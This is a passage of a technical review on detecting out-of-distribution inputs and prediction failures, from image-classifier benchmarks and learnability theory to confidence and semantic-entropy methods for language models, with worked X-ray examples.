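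A detector's good benchmark result on one network is also weak evidence that it will work well on another. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one architecture but were trained differently. Detection improved with classifier accuracy at first, then declined as advanced training methods raised accuracy further. No detector was best for every classifier. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that for vision-language models, too, changing only the underlying model can change which detector performs best.

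Some poor results come from errors in the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set included a class the model had been trained on, so a detector was penalized for correctly recognizing that class as familiar. Correcting the error raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this as a complement to the critique by Li and colleagues, who used cleaner benchmarks.

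### What can be learned without OOD examples

The experiments don't settle whether a different detector could do much better. Several theorems address this question, and the first limits any method that reduces an input to one number. Suppose two X-rays, A and B, receive the same score and are equally common in the training distribution. At a second hospital, A is twice as common as in training and B never appears, but everything else is the same. The scores there have the same distribution as in training, so a test that uses only the scores will raise alarms at the second hospital no more often than it raises false alarms on training-distribution data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that such undetectable shifts exist for every score that gives the same value to varied inputs, as practical scores do.

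*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that trains only on in-distribution examples and is then tested on a mix of in-distribution and OOD inputs. The paper defines detection as learnable if some algorithm approaches the best result its family of detectors can achieve as the training set grows. The same rate must hold for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions under consideration.

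Without restrictions on the OOD distributions, OOD detection is not learnable by any family of detectors that differ in which inputs they accept, because OOD inputs can overlap with in-distribution ones. Suppose tuberculosis X-rays are OOD and some look identical to healthy ones. If 10% of the images that look alike are OOD, accepting them all causes errors on 10% and rejecting them all causes errors on 90%. If 90% are OOD, the error rates are reversed. The right decision depends on how common OOD inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it, because different OOD distributions can require conflicting rankings of the same inputs.

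Removing the overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

- the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility;
- for every input, some detector in the family rejects it;
- there is no limit on how many inputs a detector in the family can accept.

In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible, and neural networks of a fixed size usually have one. But Fang and colleagues show that for such networks, given a suitable architecture, detection without overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. A guarantee that depends on that number being finite is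 of little use for any dataset a hospital could collect.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement of uniform learnability, which is that a fixed number of training examples must suffice for every distribution. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still eventually reach the desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution.

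Even this weaker demand cannot be met if we assume only that familiar and OOD inputs never coincide. For example, the familiar inputs might be a huge number of separate points on a line, and the OOD inputs might all fall on one other point. A sample includes only a few of the familiar points. A detector that accepts unseen points may accept the OOD one, while a detector that rejects them will reject most familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri used a related construction to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice whenever the family contains a perfect detector.

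OOD detection is non-uniformly learnable if every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept any input that falls inside a ball. No OOD input can do so, so the detector catches them all. It raises false alarms on familiar inputs that lie outside every ball, but these become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, detection is uniformly learnable, because a fixed number of balls can cover them.

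That number can be enormous. Fifty balls of radius 1 can cover a line 100 units long, but if familiar inputs filled a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 100 units, covering it would take more than 50^10 balls, or about 10^17. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which may be why detectors can work with realistic amounts of data.

Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results without a fixed gap, for example by assuming a known limit on how abruptly the density of familiar inputs changes. The density must then fade to zero near the OOD region, so few familiar inputs lie close to that region. A detector can estimate the density and accept inputs only where it is clearly above zero. As with the fixed gap, this assumption gives non-uniform learnability in general and uniform learnability when the familiar region has a known maximum size.

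All of these guarantees depend on the space in which the detector measures distance or density. Photographs of dogs are easy to tell apart from photographs of cats, but the two overlapped almost completely in the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. A detector that uses those features is therefore in the overlapping case, where the theory gives the least reason to expect detection to succeed.

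## How out-of-distribution detection relates to failure detection

An OOD detector that recognized every unfamiliar input would still miss many failures, because a model can be wrong on familiar inputs. It would also flag unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right. The X-ray model may correctly label a typical healthy chest (familiar and right) or overlook a faint pneumonia (familiar and wrong). It may recognize a collapsed lung despite the odd contrast of a new scanner (unfamiliar and right) or label a case of tuberculosis "no abnormality" (unfamiliar and wrong). A failure detector and an OOD detector should both flag the tuberculosis, but only the failure detector should flag the missed pneumonia, and only the OOD detector should flag the image from the new scanner.

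Suppose the model receives 10,000 X-rays in the following mix.

| X-rays | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 9,500 | 9,025 | 475 |
| Covariate shift (a new scanner) | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| New classes (diseases outside the model's list) | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,235 | 765 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects the 500 X-rays that come from the new scanner or show new diseases. It catches 290 of the 765 failures (38%) but also discards 210 correct predictions. Of the 9,500 predictions it accepts, 475 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Developers would have measured this same error rate on in-distribution data before deployment, so perfect OOD detection can restore a model's tested accuracy but not improve on it. The detector's AUROC is 100% for OOD detection but only 68% for failure detection.

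A failure detector that also rejected 500 X-rays would leave fewer errors than the perfect OOD detector only if the model had misclassified more than 290 of them, a precision above 58%. That precision is hard to reach when fewer than 8% of predictions are wrong, so a perfect OOD detector might do better than a realistic failure detector.

The share of failures an OOD detector catches also depends on how accurate the model is on in-distribution data. If the model were wrong on only 1% of in-distribution X-rays, it would make 95 errors on them, and the same detector would catch 290 of 385 failures, or 75%. As a model improves on familiar data, unfamiliar inputs cause a larger share of its remaining errors.

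### Model scope

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the model's scope, not by its training distribution. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. If f(x) is the model's prediction for x and Ω(x) is the ground truth, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Detecting inputs outside a model's scope, the set of inputs it handles correctly, is the same task as failure detection. Two networks trained on the same X-rays share a training distribution but usually make different mistakes, so they have different scopes and need different monitors. This definition also avoids the question of how bright an image must be to count as OOD. A brightened photograph of a cat is in scope if the model still answers "cat". A tester with labeled images can easily check whether the model's answer is correct, so Guérin and colleagues see no reason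 to test monitors on a substitute task.

To test how good a substitute OOD detection is, they used three image collections as training data (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three had covariate shifts, and three came from adversarial attacks. With two networks, the 27 pairings gave 54 test scenarios.

They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in a test because the tester knows where each image came from. On new classes, every alarm flagged a real error, but in the median scenario the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It missed a larger share under covariate shift and adversarial attack, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

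Recall near 93% may overstate how well an OOD detector finds errors, because recall depends on how many OOD images are in the test. With equal numbers of familiar and new-class images and a 5% error rate on the familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector catches about 95% of errors. Among the 9,700 X-rays in the example that did not come from the new scanner, a perfect detector catches only 200 of the 675 errors, or 30%. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) calls the share of OOD images in a widely used benchmark, which can exceed half, unrealistically high.

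Guérin and colleagues then ranked six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, first by how well they detected OOD images and then by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at detecting OOD images. The benefit of ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing a softmax or energy score, was also clearest when errors were the target. All the monitors except Outside-the-Box used the threshold with the best F1 score, a criterion that Dang and colleagues later found can favor rejecting every input. The exact rankings are therefore less certain than the finding that they change with the target.

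Whether a monitor is meant to detect OOD inputs or failures also affects how to build it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat all 50,000 as familiar, but a failure detector should not treat the 127 as safe. Their features are often outliers, which enlarge the boxes that Outside-the-Box draws. Excluding misclassified training images raised the monitor's average recall for errors from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

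### FD-Shifts and the softmax baseline

Jaeger and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022 and built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare methods from separate research fields. They objected that the usual OOD test rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. FD-Shifts instead scores every method on the classifier's errors, using AURC, the selective risk averaged over all coverages.

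The benchmark has six image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photos of house numbers and camera-trap photos of animals. It tests each method on ordinary test images and on several kinds of shift: withheld sub-classes, new locations, 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, and new classes. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's errors on familiar images, so the results measure only how well a method separates new-class images from correct predictions.

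The table gives AURC (lower is better) for three scores on vision transformers. Maximum logit (the largest output before softmax) and Mahalanobis distance come from OOD research. The new-class figures are high for every method because those tests contain many images that the classifier cannot get right.

| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
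| CIFAR-100, no shift | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, withheld sub-classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Camera traps, no shift | 8.6% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| Camera traps, new locations | 7.1% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
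| Camera traps, new species | 26.7% | 27.1% | 36.0% |

Softmax did best on every test in the table that had no new classes, sometimes by a wide margin. The OOD methods never won by more than two points. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that these methods were useful mainly for new classes from a completely different context, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of objects, and that their advantage mostly disappeared for new classes closer to the training data. The results in the table are slightly more favorable to the OOD methods, since both had a small lead when the new classes came from CIFAR-10.

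This study tested two versions of the softmax baseline, one using a single run of the network and one averaging the softmax over 50 runs with dropout. Choosing between them could matter more than choosing a newer method. For the vision transformer on camera-trap images, the single run had a better AURC on new locations (7.1% compared with 14.5%), while averaging had a better AURC on new species (16.3% compared with 26.7%).

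FD-Shifts also tested a common reason for treating the two tasks separately. If failures on familiar data come from ambiguous inputs and failures on new classes come from gaps in learning, the best measure for detecting each kind of failure should be one that targets its cause. Jaeger and colleagues compared expected entropy, which is meant to capture ambiguity, with mutual information, which measures disagreement among dropout runs. Both were computed from the same kind of runs. Expected entropy was generally better on ordinary test images, as predicted, but mutual information was not generally better under shift. When house numbers were the new classes for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information had an AURC of 45.3%, worse than the 42.9% for expected entropy.

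These results are from 2022, and later work supports the main one. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested a larger set of scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using both AURC and AUGRC. Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were again the best at detecting errors on familiar data for both kinds of network. In 2026, Shin and Kim's CANARY improved on softmax confidence by adding to it rather than replacing it.

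The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs can depend on the type of network and how far the inputs are from the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near datasets, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mainly those that measure how much of an input's features cannot be reconstructed from the main directions of the training features.

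They link these differences to how tightly each class's features cluster around their average. Scores that use class averages or decision boundaries work better when the clusters are tight. They used eight such measurements on the training data to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network, without any OOD examples. They trained the predictor on one convolutional architecture, and it worked on another. The best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best available score than any single fixed choice did, closing 55% to 80% of the remaining gap. However, this calculation assumes that the user picks the best score on the shortlist, and the method does not identify which one that is.

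### Reasons to keep OOD detection

OOD detection is still useful for inputs from new classes. The classifier's answer is always wrong on these inputs, so an OOD alarm is always a correct failure alarm. Softmax confidence is also least reliable on these inputs.

The 210 correct predictions that the perfect OOD detector discarded may also matter less than they seem to. Suppose a silent failure counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of 0.1, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule. Accepting all 300 images from the new scanner gives a total loss of 90, and rejecting them all gives 30. The hospital should therefore reject them unless it can tell the 210 right answers from the 90 wrong ones. Over all 10,000 X-rays, perfect OOD detection lowers the total loss from 765 to 525. If the loss from a rejection were more than 0.3, rejecting every image from the new scanner would be a mistake.

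Some correct answers on unfamiliar inputs are also luck. A model that outputs "no abnormality" for any image too dark to read will be right whenever the patient is healthy. The images it gets right are within the model's scope by Guérin and colleagues' definition, but a clinician would not want to rely on the answers. The definition applies to single predictions, but the luck shows only in the error rate over many dark images.

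OOD detection has the practical advantage of not needing labeled failures, which are scarce for an accurate model. A developer can set the cutoff using familiar inputs alone and test the detector on knee X-rays without asking a radiologist to diagnose them. Maximum softmax probability shares part of this advantage, since a developer can set its threshold for a chosen coverage without labels. The developer does not learn how many errors will get through in either case.

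Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs in tests of failure detection, and they note that most OOD methods can serve as failure detectors without modification. They disagree with OOD researchers mainly about what should count as success.

Judging OOD detectors by whether they help avoid wrong answers also weakens one criticism of them. Li and colleagues objected that scores based on uncertainty confuse inputs that are hard to label with inputs from another distribution. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that this confusion may not matter under that measure. The model would misclassify many of the hard inputs, so a system should reject them anyway. A score fails at the combined task of rejecting misclassified and OOD inputs when it confuses right answers with wrong ones.

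### The optimal rule for both kinds of rejection

If a system should reject both likely errors and OOD inputs, it has to weigh one reason against the other. Three quantities determine the best decision for an input x:

- π, the share of all inputs that are OOD;
- r(x), the probability that the prediction is wrong if x is in-distribution;
- g(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x), which is how many times likelier x is under the OOD distribution than under the training distribution.

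For OOD detection alone, g(x) is the best possible score, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains. For the combined task, suppose again that a silent failure costs 1 and a rejection costs c, and count every accepted OOD input as a failure. Inputs like x come from the training distribution and the OOD distribution in the proportion (1 − π) to π g(x). Up to a common factor, accepting x therefore costs

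(1 − π) r(x) + π g(x),

and rejecting it costs

c × [(1 − π) + π g(x)].

Rejecting is cheaper when

r(x) + (1 − c) × π / (1 − π) × g(x) > c.

If there are no OOD inputs, π is 0 and the formula becomes Chow's rule. If the model never makes errors on familiar inputs, r(x) is 0 and only g(x) matters, as in pure OOD detection.

Suppose c is 0.1, 2% of X-rays show new diseases, and the model gives its prediction for an image a well-calibrated probability of 0.94, so r(x) is 0.06. Chow's rule accepts the prediction. The combined rule rejects it if the image is more than about 2.2 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the training distribution. If new diseases were 100 times rarer, the image would have to be about 222 times as likely for the combined rule to reject it.

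Franc and colleagues proved a more general version, in which some mistakes can be worse than others. They also considered developers who cannot quantify how bad mistakes are and instead set a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of OOD inputs to accept. The best score is still r(x) plus a constant times g(x). In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues independently derived a rule of the same form.

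The softmax probability alone cannot replace this sum. Suppose that, given everything visible in an X-ray, the probabilities are 0.90 for tuberculosis, 0.09 for pneumonia, and 0.005 each for a collapsed lung and no abnormality. A model trained only on the last three classes must make their probabilities sum to 1, so even if it has learned their proportions perfectly, it gives pneumonia 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90. For another X-ray, which certainly shows one of these three classes, the probabilities might be 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.8, the model accepts the X-ray that probably shows tuberculosis and rejects the other one. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that thresholds on softmax probability can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions when there is an unseen class.

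A perfect OOD score is not enough either. Franc and colleagues constructed an example in which inputs are numbers, three known classes center on −1, 1 and 3, and OOD inputs cluster tightly around 3. They required a system to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With the OOD score g(x) alone, the classifier got 15.7% of the accepted familiar inputs wrong, and with the best weighted sum of the two scores, 13.3%. With the error score r(x) alone, no threshold met the requirement. Of these methods, g(x) was the best at detecting OOD inputs but the worst at detecting errors on familiar data, and the reverse was true of r(x). The OOD inputs lie at the center of a known class, where the classifier is usually right, so its confidence doesn't distinguish them from familiar inputs. Rejecting them also means rejecting some of the easiest familiar inputs.

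Applying the rule requires π and the OOD distribution, which developers rarely know. The rule also treats every accepted OOD input as a failure, which is right for new classes but not for the 210 correct predictions on images from the new scanner. Xia and Bouganis restrict their study to new classes for this reason and leave covariate shift to later work. Under covariate shift, a system would need an estimate of the error probability that remains accurate on changed images.

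### SIRC and plug-in estimators

Since g(x) is unknown, practical methods replace it with an OOD score computed from the network. Xia and Bouganis first showed why using such a score alone can be harmful. A standard OOD test counts a familiar image as familiar even if the classifier gets it wrong, so a detector can improve its result by becoming more confident about such misclassified images, which makes it worse at detecting failures.

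Their own method, softmax information retaining combination (SIRC), starts with softmax uncertainty and increases it when a second score suggests that the input is unfamiliar. One choice for the second score is the residual, the part of an input's features that lies outside the main directions of the training features. Let p be the maximum softmax probability and z the number of standard deviations by which the input looks less familiar than the average training image. With the default settings, SIRC's uncertainty is

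(1 − p) × (1 + exp(z − 3)).

For p = 0.94, the uncertainty is 0.063 for an image of average familiarity (z = 0), 0.12 at z = 3 and 1.27 at z = 6. Ordinary images have z well below 3, so SIRC barely changes their order.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with a network that recognizes 200 ImageNet classes and gets 19% of test images wrong. They set each threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions and measured how often the system also accepted wrong predictions and OOD inputs. The OOD figures are averages over nine datasets. ViM combines the energy score with the residual.

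| Score | Wrong predictions accepted on familiar images | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, softmax probability and residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

Energy accepted fewer OOD images than softmax but many more errors on familiar images. At these rates, energy would produce fewer silent failures than softmax only if there were more than about 2.2 OOD images for every error the classifier made on a familiar image. The 10,000 X-rays include 200 images from a new class and 475 familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. If the scores performed as well on the X-rays as they did in these results, softmax would accept about 334 of these 675 failures, energy about 402, and either version of SIRC about 317. SIRC would therefore be the best choice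 for this mix, but it would accept only about 5% fewer failures than softmax.

Which method works better also depends on the type of OOD image. ViM accepted 0.3% of images of random noise, compared with 56.8% for softmax. On photographs from iNaturalist, ViM accepted 57.0% and softmax 33.2%. Xia and Bouganis varied how common OOD images were and the penalty for accepting them. Softmax was best when errors on familiar images dominated, and SIRC with entropy and residual improved on it most consistently in the other settings. Energy and ViM were useful mainly when OOD images were common and looked very different from the training data.

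SIRC multiplies the two kinds of evidence, whereas the optimal rule adds them. If p is 0.9999, SIRC's uncertainty at z = 6 is only about 0.002, so it can accept a very confident prediction even on a strange input. Narasimhan and colleagues proposed plug-in estimators, which insert a confidence score and an OOD score into the optimal sum. They measured risk averaged over all rejection rates, weighting accepted OOD images three times as heavily as errors on familiar images. With CIFAR-100 as training data and house numbers as OOD data, the average risk was 0.318 for softmax, 0.270 for SIRC and 0.204 for the plug-in estimator. SIRC and the plug-in estimator both used the residual.

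But adding the scores also makes the system more vulnerable to a bad OOD score. When the OOD data were images of textures, the same plug-in estimator averaged 0.461, worse than softmax at 0.350 and SIRC at 0.355. With a network trained on ImageNet, the estimator was the best method on five of eight OOD collections and worse than softmax on the other three. The sum is optimal only if its second term is the true density ratio. SIRC gives up some of the possible benefit, but a poor substitute for that ratio harms its results less.

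Another version learns the density ratio from unlabeled inputs that the system receives during use, which mix familiar and OOD images. Narasimhan and colleagues train part of the network to distinguish the original training images from this mixture, then correct for the familiar images in it. A hospital could do this without diagnosing the new X-rays. When only 10% of the mixture was OOD but those images came from the same collection as the OOD test images, the average risk on textures was 0.218, compared with 0.402 for softmax. When the two sets of OOD images came from different collections, the versions that used no OOD data often did better. The method may therefore suit a known, recurring kind of unfamiliar input better than the first case of a new disease.

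Franc and colleagues also tested weighted sums on real images, and the gains were small. With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, combining softmax with nearest-neighbor distance gave an OOD AUROC of 89.6%, the same as the distance alone and above softmax's 87.1%. At a threshold that accepted 80% of familiar images, the error rate among the accepted images was 0.652% for the combination, 0.665% for the distance and 0.676% for softmax.

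### Two scores with two thresholds

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), Li, Sha and colleagues accept a prediction only if the input's OOD score passes one threshold and its confidence score passes another, a method they call double scoring. This is easier to explain than a weighted sum, but it can accept an input that is moderately suspicious on both scores. For example, if the error probability contributes 0.06 to the optimal sum and the OOD term contributes 0.05, the total is 0.11. The optimal rule with c = 0.1 rejects this input, but two separate thresholds of 0.1 accept it.

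Li, Sha and colleagues introduce two metrics, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, to evaluate such systems. Both count an accepted prediction as a success only if the input is in-distribution and the prediction is correct. For DS-F1, precision is the share of accepted predictions that are successes, and recall is the number of successes divided by the number of in-distribution inputs. DS-F1 is the highest F1 score over all pairs of thresholds. DS-AURC extends AURC to pairs of thresholds. Many pairs accept the same share of in-distribution inputs, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest selective risk for each share and averages those risks.

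Joint metrics can rank two classifiers when each does better on a different test. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 classifier in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes parts of images into one another. The CutMix classifier was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but its confidence scores were worse at separating its errors from its correct predictions. The ordinarily trained classifier scored better on both joint metrics.

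Double scoring can never do worse than single scoring on these metrics, because the search can set either threshold low enough to have no effect. The search also chooses the thresholds on the test images, so some improvement is almost automatic, and what matters more is how large it is. The table gives DS-AURC for softmax alone and for softmax combined with the OOD score that worked best on each test.

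| Network and training data | OOD images | Softmax alone | With best OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near | 20.2% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Near | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Far | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Near | 16.8% | 14.6% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Far | 4.8% | 3.9% |

For near-OOD images, adding an OOD score lowered the average risk by only 3% with ResNet-18 and 6% with DeiT-B. DS-F1 changed even less, rising from 67.4 to 67.7 and from 70.6 to 70.7. With DINOv3, the average risk fell by 13%, closer to the 18% reduction for far-OOD images. This fits Barkley and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained networks make near-OOD detection easier, and suggests that adding an OOD score may become more useful as features improve. But different OOD scores worked best in different tests, so a developer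 who had to choose one in advance would probably gain less.

In the hardest case, near-OOD inputs, training the classifier better reduced risk more than adding an OOD score. Li, Sha and colleagues developed SURE+, a training recipe that uses altered and blended images, searches for flat minima, and averages the network's weights. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% and lowered the near-OOD risk from 20.2% to 17.3% with softmax alone. Adding the best OOD score to the ordinary classifier lowered that risk only to 19.6%.

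Li, Sha and colleagues also checked whether double scoring still helps when the thresholds come from different data. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 images with CIFAR-10 as OOD, then tested them with handwritten digits as OOD. Double scoring had an F1 score of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for the confidence threshold alone and 24.9 for the OOD threshold alone. With thresholds chosen on the test images, double scoring would have reached 31.9. Tuning on the wrong kind of OOD image therefore lowered the F1 score by 5.9 points, more than five times the 1.1 points that double scoring gained over the OOD threshold alone.

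## Failure detection for language models

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and no list could contain every acceptable answer. A model describing an X-ray might write "collapsed lung", the medical term "pneumothorax", or a full sentence about air around the left lung. It might also name the right condition but the wrong lung, and a tester has to decide whether a partly wrong answer counts as a failure.

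The term "out-of-distribution" is also hard to apply to large language models. Their training data includes much of the public internet, and developers rarely document that data in detail, so a hospital can seldom tell whether a question resembles it. Most researchers who study these models therefore try to detect wrong answers or unanswerable questions instead.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model uses softmax to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then selects one. Multiplying the probabilities of the selected tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get lower probabilities because they have more tokens, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

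These scores take almost no compute, but they mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. Suppose a model gives "collapsed lung" a probability of 0.45, "pneumothorax" 0.35 and "pneumonia" 0.20. The first two terms mean the same thing, so the model gives that diagnosis a total probability of 0.80, but the top answer scores only 0.45.

Whether a high token probability indicates a correct answer can also depend on how the model is used. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models with and without their reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer's tokens was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off, but of a wrong one with reasoning on.

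In clinical text, the source may also be wrong. Aguirre-Chavez and Sankaran (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, used a language model to extract the degree of narrowing in 5,225 coronary vessels from the scan reports of 1,045 patients. Token-level and self-reported uncertainty helped identify extractions that disagreed with an expert's annotations, but not discordance in the underlying clinical data. Presumably, a model can be rightly confident that it has copied a report accurately even when the report is mistaken.

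### Confidence stated in words

Users can also ask a model how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after each answer. GPT-5 was right on 91.1% of questions, with an average calibration error of 6.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 88.6%, with an error of 6.0 points. Gemini 2.5 was right on 90.4% but was overconfident, with an error of 9.4 points. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine.

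Those errors are fairly small, but good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, as with image classifiers. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, Gemini's average stated confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's averages were 75.1% and 72.7%, a gap too small to be much use for any single patient.

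*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar problem with two open models on exam questions. Adjusting one temperature setting removed most of their calibration error, but withholding the least confident answers helped substantially only with the most accurate model.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Two models scored better than the human tester. Several others had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than if they had guessed at random and stated their true chance of being right.

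### Semantic entropy

Asking a language model the same question several times can reveal errors that are not apparent from a single answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method for detecting such arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

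Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. "Collapsed lung" and "pneumothorax" do, but "pneumonia" and "pneumonia in the left lung" do not, because the first does not imply the second. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

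H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …).

Suppose that ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had the same meaning, H would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30.

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 706 questions about medical images. The researchers sampled 15 answers to each question from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older models, and withheld answers when the entropy was above 0.3. They calculated entropy with base-10 logarithms, so the 0.80 in the example would become 0.35, just above the threshold. The table shows the outcomes implied by their results.

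| Model | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Withheld but right | Withheld and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 255 | 79 | 110 | 262 |
| GPT-4.1 | 341 | 158 | 46 | 161 |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on accepted ones, but the filter withheld more than half of its answers, including 110 correct ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%. (The abstract gives 63.8%, which does not match the results for the two datasets that make up the total.)

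The filter worked worst on questions about abnormalities, which matter most to patients. GPT-4o was right on 13.6% of these 125 questions. The filter accepted 11 of its answers, and 7 of those were wrong. It accepted 31 of GPT-4.1's answers, and 28 of those were wrong, a slightly higher error rate than without the filter.

### Wrong answers that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives with randomness turned off and repeats, in meaning, in all 15 sampled answers. In one case, all 15 of GPT-4o's sampled answers meant "Noncontrast MRI", which was wrong. Such errors have a semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so no correct answer can look more certain by this measure. The AUROC for detecting them with semantic entropy should therefore be at most 50%. In eight tests it ranged from 36%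 to 54%, and differences in sampling or grouping may explain the values slightly above 50%.

The other signals also did worse on errors that repeat. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 82% | 63% |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its own answer | 76% | 63% |
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
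| Probe on internal states | 92% | 79% |
| Probes on two models | 94% | 87% |

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about the same number of repeated errors, or slightly more. As models improve, errors that checking for agreement cannot detect may therefore make up a growing share of the total.

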